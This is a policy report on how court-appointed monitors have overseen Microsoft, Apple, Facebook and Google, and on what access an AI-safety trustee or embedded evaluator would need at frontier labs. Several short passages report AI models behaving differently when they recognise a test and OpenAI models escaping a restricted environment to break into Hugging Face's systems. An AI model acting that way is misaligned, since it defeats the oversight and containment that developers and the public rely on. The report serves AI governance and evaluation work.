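American monitors have done best when they could test a company's products or documents themselves, and worst when they mostly checked the company's own account of its controls. The software experts on Microsoft's Technical Committee kept finding faults in documents that Microsoft had to give its rivals, and Microsoft eventually rewrote them. An accounting firm approved Facebook's privacy controls during the years when data on tens of millions of users reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Apple's monitor could question executives but not investigate whether they were obeying the law. A new committee of experts at Google has strong powers but has hardly begun to use them.

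### Microsoft's Technical Committee

The 2002 judgment against Microsoft dealt partly with communications protocols, the rules computers follow when they exchange information. Microsoft had to license the protocols that let Windows desktop computers work with its servers, and to document them well enough for rivals to build compatible products. Such documentation can look complete but omit a detail that a rival's product needs to work, so a programmer has to check it.

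The committee's three members could interview Microsoft's staff, inspect its records and study its source code, all at Microsoft's expense. They could not order Microsoft to fix anything. They reported to the federal and state governments that had brought the case, and those governments could go back to court. The judgment kept the committee's findings out of evidence, so the governments mainly used them to decide where to look and what to demand.

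The committee logged each fault it found as a "technical documentation issue" for Microsoft to resolve. By early 2006 the governments doubted that Microsoft could use this work to improve the documents in time, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court. The governments welcomed Microsoft's offer to show licensees its Windows server source code at no extra cost, but the documents still needed work. Microsoft then began rewriting them to a specification it had agreed with the committee and with Craig Hunt, an expert for a group of states led by California, according to a later department report. The committee therefore helped set the standard for the documents as well as judge the results.

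The rewritten documents held up fairly well at first. *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2007), a status report to the court, says that Microsoft was maintaining their quality and keeping up with newly reported faults. It also warns that nobody could draw final conclusions without much more testing. When the committee later began to read the text more closely, the rate of new faults rose. The U.S. Department of Justice called this "entirely expected", because the committee would find more faults as it put more effort into reading. A similar rise at an AI company could mean that its models had become less safe, or only that the trustee had started testing harder. The authority would need to know how much testing had produced each count.

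The repairs took so long that the court and the parties repeatedly extended the judgment, which was due to expire in November 2007. In May 2006 Microsoft agreed to extend the protocol terms by two years and not to oppose three more if the Department of Justice asked for them, according to Channel Insider's *Court Asked to Modify Final Judgement Against Microsoft*. In January 2008 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended other parts of the judgment to November 2009 as well. eWeek's *Microsoft Gets Two More Years of Court Oversight* reports that she blamed "extreme and unforeseen delay" in producing usable documents. Several states had wanted five more years. The parties later agreed on another 18 months, and the oversight ended in May 2011, eight and a half years after it began.

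The committee was good at finding faults, and its findings were hard to dispute because a programmer could test a document by following it. Neil Barrett, the European trustee, also found Microsoft's documents inadequate. But rivals had to wait years for documents they needed at the start. AI companies replace their models much faster than that. A trustee that found a broken safeguard would need the company to repair it within weeks, or an authority that could delay the next release.

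### Apple's e-books monitor

In July 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with five book publishers to raise the price of e-books. That October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, as monitor for two years. *Report of the External Compliance Monitor* (Bromwich 2014) explains that his task was to assess Apple's internal antitrust policies, procedures and training. He had no role in setting e-book prices or approving Apple's contracts with publishers.

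Bromwich started work six days after his appointment, and Apple soon tried to have him removed. Gruber (2015), quoting a *Wall Street Journal* report, lists Apple's complaints that Bromwich had begun too early, gone beyond his mandate and was charging an exorbitant $1,000 an hour. Apple also resisted his early requests to interview its most senior executives and directors.

In February 2014 a federal appeals court let Bromwich continue but endorsed a narrow reading of his role. He could examine whether Apple's compliance programme was suitable and how Apple explained it to staff, but not whether staff were obeying antitrust law. His interviews and document requests had to stay within the same limits.

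Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *The Apple e-book antitrust monitor finally got his sit-down with Tim Cook*, reports that Bromwich's second six months seemed to go better than the first and he finally met Apple's chief executive. But in the spring of 2015, Bromwich told the court that Apple's cooperation had "sharply declined" that year, according to Neumeister (2015), in *Court monitor*.

In May 2015 the appeals court refused to remove Bromwich but criticised his conduct, including his submission of a statement alongside the government's brief against Apple (Elmer-DeWitt, 2015, *Here's where Apple's antitrust monitor crossed the line*). Apple had attacked him personally, so his wish to reply was understandable, but replying made him look like the government's ally in a dispute with the company he was monitoring. An authority that appoints a trustee at an AI company should expect such disputes and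 do the arguing itself.

In his last report, in October 2015, Bromwich said Apple had worked "diligently" on its compliance programme but had resisted some of his requests for information to the end, according to AppleInsider's *Antitrust monitor again bemoans Apple's lack of cooperation in final report*. The monitorship ended that month, on schedule.

Apple therefore ended up with better policies and training, but the monitor could not say whether anyone at Apple behaved differently as a result. A trustee at an AI company would have the same problem if its mandate covered only safety procedures. It might confirm that engineers had taken a course on handling dangerous models, but not be allowed to ask how they had handled one.

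The case also shows how much trouble a vague mandate can cause. Apple was the only company in the e-books case that went to trial instead of settling, so it would probably have resented any monitor. But the two sides would have had less to fight about if the terms had named the people Bromwich could interview and set his rate in advance.

### The privacy assessments of Facebook

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about the privacy of their data. The order required an independent third party to assess Facebook's privacy programme within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC. The first assessment, which covered written policies and samples of data, found that the programme met or exceeded the FTC's requirements.

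PwC had no powers over Facebook beyond those in its contract with the company. Its task was to give the FTC an opinion on Facebook's controls. Its April 2017 report was favourable. According to CPO Magazine, 30 of the report's 54 pages described how PwC had tested Facebook's practices.

By the time of PwC's 2017 privacy audit, Facebook had known for more than a year about one of the largest misuses of its data. In 2014 a researcher's quiz app had collected information on its users and their Facebook friends, most of whom had never seen the app. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, and as many as 87 million people were affected. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, but the public did not grasp its scale until March 2018. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* notes that it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC. Either PwC relied on a company that was withholding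 the most important fact, or it knew about the transfer and still gave a favourable opinion.

#### How an assessment can pass while the harm occurs

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, explains why such an opinion could be accurate and still give the FTC little information. PwC's reports were attestations, though people often called them audits. In an attestation, the company's managers make a statement about their own controls, called an assertion, and the accountant gives an opinion on whether it is fair.

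Suppose a social network's managers state that every app developer must accept the company's data policy. An accountant checks a sample of developers, finds that each accepted it, and truthfully reports that the control works. The accountant did not check whether the developers obey the policy, or whether the policy lets apps collect far too much data. If the managers never mention a risk, the accountant may have no reason to look at it.

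The IAPP similarly distinguishes an audit, which measures a company against criteria set in advance by someone else, from an assessment of this kind, which certifies that the company meets a standard it set for itself. PwC appeared to concede the point to *The New York Times*.

Gray called the reviews "woefully inadequate", Courthouse News reports. She had to work from heavily redacted copies, so she may have missed some of PwC's better tests. She had also worked at the FTC and then joined DuckDuckGo, which competes with Google in search. Google was under a similar FTC order. But her main argument is about the form of the review, which she could see even in the redacted reports.

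Even with better access to Facebook's systems, an assessor could not have found the researcher's transfer of the data in the company's source code, because it happened outside Facebook. But a technical expert who asked what apps could collect would have found that they could take data about users' friends, which was a standard feature of Facebook's service at the time. An assessor with a broader mandate could have reported this as a risk before anyone misused it.

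AI companies could pass the same kind of review. If a developer said that its safety team approved each model before release, a reviewer could confirm that every model had a signed approval without learning whether the tests behind it were any good.

#### What the 2019 order changed

Gray's most drastic recommendation was that the FTC stop relying on attestations. Failing that, Gizmodo reports, she wanted the FTC to say in more detail what assessors must cover. They would have to map how consumer data moved through the company's systems and analyse any violations during the review period.

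The FTC took up much of the same concern when it announced a new order against Facebook in July 2019, along with a $5 billion penalty. The new order changed the assessments in several ways:

- The FTC must approve the assessor and can remove it.
- The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests itself, and may not rely mainly on statements by Facebook's managers.
- Facebook may not mislead the assessor.
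- The assessor reports every quarter to a new privacy committee of Facebook's board.

Facebook still pays the assessor, but it has much less control over the choice of assessor and what the assessor examines. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must also personally certify that the company is complying, and could face penalties for a false certification.

In May 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected the FTC's accusation that it had broken the order. The assessor's findings were more useful to the FTC than another favourable opinion would have been, although they do not show that users' data had become safer.

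### Google's new committee

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. He decided on the remedies in September 2025 and issued the binding judgment that December. The judgment limits the deals Google can make to get its products, including its AI app Gemini, onto phones and browsers, and requires it to share some search data with rivals. A five-person Technical Committee appointed by the court helps the federal and state governments enforce these terms and has a right to examine Google's source code. The committee therefore already oversees a frontier AI developer, although it has no authority over AI safety.

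#### Members and powers

Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), the federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member of a technical committee. Those three members choose the other two by majority vote, and the court appoints all five. Members cannot have worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months, and cannot work for either while they serve or for a year afterwards, unless the court allows it.

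Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* describes the committee's five members. The Justice Department chose the chair, Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive. The states chose Gerry Campbell, formerly of AOL, and Google chose the Cornell economist John Abowd. Dirk Bergemann, a Yale economist and computer scientist, and CJ Saretto, the chief technology officer of a legal services company, joined them in May 2026. Saretto also worked at Microsoft, which competes with Google in search. He left in 2015, well outside the six-month limit, but Google could still worry about having two former Microsoft employees on the committee.

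The committee can:

- interview any Google employee and copy any document that employees hold;
- get reasonable access to any system or building that employees can use;
- study and interact with Google's source code and algorithms;
- investigate complaints from outsiders and keep their names secret;
- hire staff and consultants at Google's expense, if the governments approve.

The committee must alert the governments immediately if it has reason to believe that Google has broken the judgment or is trying to get round its "intended purposes". It can therefore report deliberate attempts to defeat a remedy even if Google has kept to the remedy's exact terms. The governments can also use the committee's reports as evidence when they ask the court to enforce the judgment, which the Microsoft judgment did not allow.

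The judgment makes it costly for Google to dispute fees as Apple did. Google must raise any objection within ten days of a bill, prove that the amount is unreasonable and put the disputed money in escrow, where neither side can use it. Even if Google wins, it usually has to pay the committee's legal costs.

But the committee cannot order Google to change anything, and its members may not speak publicly about their work. Google can also challenge any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires. Mehta was "wary of being called in as a referee" (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025), but he allowed these challenges because both sides agreed to them.

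#### A slow first year

The governments wanted the members to work full time for salaries like those of senior Silicon Valley executives, but Google objected, PYMNTS reports. Mehta appointed the first three members in January 2026, but they could not start until everyone had agreed on their contracts, confidentiality and protection from lawsuits, which took until 30 March.

By early May the members still lacked an agreement on access to source code. Google had sent its first draft in mid-April, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). The members had also asked in early April to interview a Google employee who knew about security standards, and a month later Google had not named one. Google responded faster to a demand for documents about its existing deals to supply search results to other companies,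 sending some documents within four days.

Mehta had expected the committee to need a year to set itself up, and the governments did not expect rivals to receive any data before late autumn 2026. An AI developer could release several models in that time. The European Commission avoids some of these negotiations by publishing a template mandate before any case begins. An authority could do the same for AI companies, and could also delay a settlement from taking effect until the company had signed the agreement on technical access.

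#### Confidential evidence and later jobs

The governments and Google also disagreed over how much evidence from outsiders Google could see. Google wanted everything from other companies that the committee had considered in making a recommendation. In his *Order* of 29 May (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), Mehta limited this to material that the committee had relied on for the important parts of its recommendation, because he feared that rivals would otherwise hold back information. Employees of an AI company would have even more reason to stay quiet if their employer could read whatever they gave the trustee.

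Google's rivals have their own interests in the committee's work. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a blueprint for the committee, and one of its contributors works for DuckDuckGo, which could benefit from Google's data. Complaints from competitors can alert a monitor to a breach, but the monitor still has to check them independently.

By August the two sides were working out which jobs the committee's members and staff could take afterwards. They proposed a list of competitors that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). Members and staff would need the court's permission to join a company on the list within a year of leaving the committee. The list covers most of an AI researcher's likely employers. Under the proposal, people could ask for an exception if their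 new job had nothing to do with search, search advertising or chatbots.

The committee's future also depends on appeals by Google and the Justice Department, which have jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google has also told Mehta that the governments are demanding measures that go beyond his ruling, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. In September 2026, a ruling in a separate case about Google's advertising technology required another monitor, according to Hale (2026), in *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules*.

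### Testing the product or checking the paperwork

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Powers | Access | What the monitor found | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002–2011 | Investigate and advise the governments | Staff, records and source code | Many faults in the protocol documents | Microsoft rewrote the documents, years late |
| Apple, 2013–2015 | Assess antitrust policies and training, and report to the court | Interviews and documents within that task | A better compliance programme, but poor cooperation | Policies and training improved; the effect on conduct is unknown |
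| Facebook under the 2012 order | Give an opinion on the company's controls | Policies, controls and samples that related to the company's own statements | Controls that worked well enough | Little until the scandal led to a new order |
| Google search, since 2026 | Investigate, handle complaints and advise the governments | Staff, records, systems and source code, on agreed terms | No published findings about breaches | Too early to tell |

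The comparison between Microsoft and Facebook matters most for an AI company. Microsoft's committee used the documents as a rival would and found where they failed. PwC tested Facebook's controls, but mainly to see whether they matched Facebook's description of them. An AI trustee could likewise confirm that the company had a procedure for testing a model's safeguards, but the trustee would have to try to get past the safeguards to discover that one did not work.

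But four cases cannot show that technical access made the difference. Microsoft had lost in court and did not control two of the committee's three seats, whereas Facebook had settled and chose its own assessor. Microsoft's committee also had an easier question, since it is simpler to tell whether a document works than whether a company protects privacy well enough. Google's committee has no results yet, and Apple's monitor fits neither group, because he could interview senior staff but had to confine himself to policies and training. The well-known cases are also a biased sample. The FTC has ordered privacy assessments at many companies, and some may have prevented harm without anyone noticing.

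Changes within a single company are better evidence because more of the circumstances stay the same. Microsoft's committee found more faults once it read the documents more closely. Facebook's assessor reported weaknesses after the FTC required independent testing. But Facebook had also just paid a huge penalty, and the FTC had more say over who did the work. Neither example shows how much testing an AI company would need, but they support a modest rule for the mandate: a trustee should report that a safeguard works only if it has tested the safeguard or watched someone independent test it.

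## What would a trustee need to see, and what have outside evaluators been shown?

To check an AI company's safety commitments, a monitoring trustee would need to see how the company trains, tests and uses its models, including unreleased ones. Few outsiders have had that much access. Most evaluators have tested nearly finished models over an internet connection. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that some evaluators would work inside their offices, but both companies kept some control over what these evaluators could publish. In November, for example, METR assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

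### The evidence behind each commitment

The European model mandate gives a trustee whatever access its duties require, which leaves room for argument about what that includes. An authority could settle some of these arguments in advance by specifying which commitments each kind of evidence helps to check.

| Evidence | What it would help a trustee check |
|---|---|
| Training records, and copies of a model saved at different stages of training | Whether the company tested the model as often as it promised, and slowed or stopped training when it said it would |
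| Deployment logs, which record who used a model, when and with which safeguards | Whether the promised safeguards were on, and whether staff used the model before it had passed its tests |
| Unreleased models | Whether a model reached a capability threshold before the company acknowledged it |
| Full test results, including discarded runs | Whether the company reported its results fairly |
| Internal messages and records of risk decisions | Whether the people responsible saw the results before they approved a release |
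| Incident reports | Whether the company disclosed and fixed failures as promised |
| Confidential interviews with staff | Whether the company follows its written procedures |

Some commitments need very little of this. To check that a company has published a safety framework, a trustee needs only the company's website.

Discarded runs matter because a company can run the same test in several ways. A model may score much higher on a hacking test with useful software tools than without them. A company that reported only the lower score could appear safely below its threshold.

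Even an honest summary can contain mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in an internal survey as negative. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, which gives each answer more weight. Someone who read only Anthropic's summary could not have found the mistake.

Internal messages are among the most sensitive items in the table, but a trustee may need them because formal records can make a decision look more orderly than it was. A safety committee's minutes might record that members approved a release after considering the test results, while messages from that week show that the results arrived a day after the vote.

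Interviews would help a trustee work out which records to ask for. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell on-site reviewers things they would not put in a formal reply, including concerns they have not raised with their managers.

### What outside testing misses

Outside evaluators usually reach a model through an API, which lets them send it prompts and receive its answers. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported independent tests of early model versions before release. For GPT-5, these tests covered deception, hacking, planning laboratory work and several other areas.

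This kind of testing may be enough to verify some promises about products. A trustee could check from outside whether a released chatbot refuses to help with a biological weapon, much as it could have checked whether Microsoft's browser screen appeared. But an evaluator who receives a model two weeks before release cannot tell whether the company skipped earlier tests or whether its staff have already been using the model for months.

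Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and controls as on the model. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

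An incident in July 2026 illustrates the first two reasons. During internal testing, OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research points out that nobody could have caught this by testing the final version, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. Charnock and colleagues describe how being on site helped. The investigators could ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts. But they could not send prompts to the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own),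 which were often unreliable. A trustee working on site under the same conditions would still depend on the company for some of the most important facts.

Outside evaluators' access has grown quickly. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Most of this was the company's own account of itself, like the material PwC worked from at Facebook. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Evaluators working inside companies have since found weaknesses in the monitoring of AI agents that would have been very hard to notice from outside.

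### GovAI's seven questions

The paper by Charnock and colleagues is the most detailed guide to arranging this kind of access. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published it on 21 September 2026. It concerns embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, usually while working in its offices. The paper sets out seven questions that the two sides should settle before they start:

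1. What can the evaluators examine? The paper recommends at least three areas: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions limit those agents, and whether its models are aligned.
2. How do they gather information? They should have the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who assess similar risks. A developer that refuses a request should have a specific reason and share it.
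3. How long does the assessment last? It could have a fixed or flexible length, but the paper prefers a continuous one because the models and the systems around them change so often.
4. When does it take place? The options include regular reviews, reviews after particular events and unannounced ones. Serious incidents and major changes should lead to a targeted investigation.
5. What terms govern it? The two sides should agree in advance on access, security, the evaluators' independence and legal protection.
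6. What do the evaluators publish? They should publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including their evidence, their uncertainties and any recommendations that the company has not acted on. The company may redact sensitive information, but not a finding it merely dislikes.
7. Where do serious concerns go? They should go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government body if the others fail to act.

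Charnock and colleagues start from the risks of internal AI use, so their evaluators could follow up anything that looked dangerous. A trustee would start from the company's promises and might have no right to investigate a danger that none of them covered. But if the company refused a request, a trustee could take it straight to the authority. GovAI's evaluators would have to accept the refusal or complain to the company's own executives and directors, at least until governments took on a larger role.

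### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest so far to what GovAI recommends. Six METR employees have access to internal tools and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including Accenture and SecureBio, less access and more limited rights to publish. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face.

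OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, each with its own subject. Under the common rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The terms for individual assessors are described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the extracts Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

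| Arrangement | Staff and duration | Scope and access | Veto, redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can disclose whether they affected its findings. |
| Other evaluators at Anthropic | Varies by evaluator | Less access than METR | More limited rights to publish than METR |
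| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two public reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of researchers who study the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Goodfire publishes some of what it learns. |
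| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments, starting with a single training run | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), then a test of its monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | An on-site team for six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. |

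OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise but welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

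Apollo Research's project is the closest to a trustee's work because it tests specific claims. One is that training did not reward models for undermining human control. Another is that no model has tried to do so during internal use. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around claims like these, which evaluators can try to prove or disprove.

But Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against mistakes, since an engineer may misremember an event or misdescribe another team's work, but it would also make a broken promise harder to expose. If an employee said that a manager had cancelled a test and nobody had written it down, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. A trustee could take the employee's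 account to the authority as grounds for suspicion, without asking the company to confirm it.

The restriction on Transluce is more serious for anyone checking commitments. Transluce can test at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released ones. Many promises in safety frameworks apply before release, when the public has no other way of learning about a breach. Transluce's complete findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which can halt a release.

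OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant further requests for access. Transluce can appeal to the committee and will publish a record of what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. A trustee's mandate could require nearly the same record, because it would show an authority where to press for more access.

### What a reader could check in METR's November report

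METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A trustee would need to answer a similar question if a company had promised to slow down once AI sped up its work by a certain amount.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's work at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

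Readers can check part of METR's reasoning, because they can see roughly how much its choices of method affect the result. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It estimated that scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

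The rest is much harder to examine. METR published a table of the important evidence, marking what it could and could not discuss, but Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it all together. So readers must rely on METR's judgement where other experts might well have disagreed with it. For instance, they would struggle to test its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes, but nobody outside the arrangement can repeat an analysis of redacted data.

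Readers also cannot tell whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic said they were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a good reason if the information would do that, since publishing it could intensify the race that worries both METR and Anthropic. But METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

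METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

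Anthropic's public statement left out most of the doubt, though it was not false. The omission could matter to a trustee, because a small difference can decide whether a company has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already passed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. The team behind the November assessment had seen far more, so Anthropic had more to protect in that assessment.

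### Theft, trade secrets and lawsuits

The companies have good reasons to limit access. The worst danger is the theft of model weights, since a thief could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that attackers who gained an evaluator's remote access might be able to copy the weights, disable safety controls or install a hidden way back in. The risk is greatest when evaluators can access a model's internals as well as send it prompts.

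Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. Further attacks in May included a failed attempt to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

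Working on site can reduce this danger, because the evaluator uses the company's own computers and the most sensitive material never leaves the building. It also exposes more trade secrets, since evaluators may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other fields that deal with similar problems:

- European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank and can read its systems but not change them.
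- Experts in American patent cases read source code on the owner's secured computers, may not take copies away, and have every inspection logged.
- Certain senior American bank examiners may not accept paid work from a bank they have examined for a year afterwards.

METR (2026) has its own confidentiality rules, which sort information into six levels, from public to isolated within the organisation. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with a strict enough ban on later jobs, an evaluator could be less likely to carry secrets to a competitor than the developer's own employees, who can often move directly to one.

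Some safeguards against leaks would show the company which breach the trustee suspected, such as having the company's lawyers review the trustee's notes or letting its security staff see every file the trustee opened. The authority could instead have an outside firm hold the notes and access logs, and release them to the company only if there were signs of a leak.

Outside evaluation also creates a legal risk, because a court may order an evaluator to hand over what it knows. One court made the American bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers for scrutiny takes on this risk, which its less careful competitors avoid. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators notify the developer of any such demand and ask the court to keep the material confidential. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication.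 Such clauses might persuade a nervous company to try a pilot, but they would make a trusteeship pointless.

OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is one of the seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less sense for a test that the company promised and never ran, because publishing that fact would not help an attacker.

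### Reporting to the public or to an authority

Many of these dangers come from publishing evidence rather than from letting one more trusted organisation see it. A trustee in a European merger case avoids most disputes over redaction because the Commission receives the full report in confidence. If METR had been a trustee, officials could have read the evidence that Anthropic redacted and decided whether METR had interpreted it reasonably. They would have needed the expertise to do so, and enough security that the evidence was no easier to steal from them than from anyone else who held it.

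The public, however, could end up knowing less than it does now. METR's redacted report gave readers a conclusion, a range of estimates and a description of what was missing, whereas a trustee's report may never be published. Cotra argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Competitors find it difficult to share safety methods privately, so they learn about them mainly from public documents. Scientists outside the companies would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than the companies from faster progress, so they can bring different incentives to the debate. Publication also lets others judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a lenient one. If only one agency read a trustee's reports, a lenient trustee might go unnoticed for years.

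Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but left out the prompts and code. For its early 2026 report, METR wrote a private report for each company, each company approved what METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. An authority could approve disclosures instead of the company. It would receive the trustee's full report, hear the company's objection to each sensitive passage, such as one that reveals a trade secret, and decide what to publish. The company could then no longer remove a finding simply by calling it confidential.

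Even the shortest public version should list the commitments the trustee checked, the evidence it asked for and did not get, and the conclusions that depend on withheld material. METR and Transluce already have the right to disclose much of this, so a company could hardly argue that letting a trustee disclose it would be unsafe.

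## Which safety commitments are specific enough to check?

A trustee can check a safety commitment if two competent people with the same evidence would agree on whether the company kept it. A promise to publish a document by a certain date usually meets this standard, and a promise to test a model before release meets it if the company has defined the test. A promise to keep risks acceptably low usually does not, and many of the most important promises are of this kind. Checking gets harder if the company can rewrite the promise. It also gets harder if several rivals promise to slow down together, because competition law may forbid their agreement.

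### From deadlines to standards of judgement

The table sorts real clauses from easiest to hardest to check. They come from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and from METR's collection of clauses, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Kind of commitment | Example | What a trustee would check |
|---|---|---|
| Dated act | Anthropic set a "target date" of 1 January 2027 for a better way of attacking its own safeguards. | Whether the company finished by the date |
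| Procedure | Magic, which builds coding models, will develop tests for dangerous abilities "prior to deploying frontier coding models". | Whether the steps happened, and in the right order |
| Resources | Anthropic will "resource and complete" ambitious research projects on security. | Budgets, staff and computing power |
| Standard of judgement | OpenAI will not deploy its riskier models until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. | Whether the company's reasons convince independent experts |

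Deadlines are easy to check. Gallagher reports that xAI published its full safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. But a trustee can learn little about the quality of the work from a date. Anthropic, for example, set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' results. A trustee could confirm that date in minutes, but would have to study the comparison to decide whether Anthropic had met the goal.

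Procedures can be checked if it is clear when they apply. Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the score on one benchmark rose to 84.6%, from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, when the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first answered that the evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had carried out further ones. A trustee could have found out from Google's records which tests the company ran and when. Almost everyone would agree that this increase was material, but people could disagree about a rise of five points.

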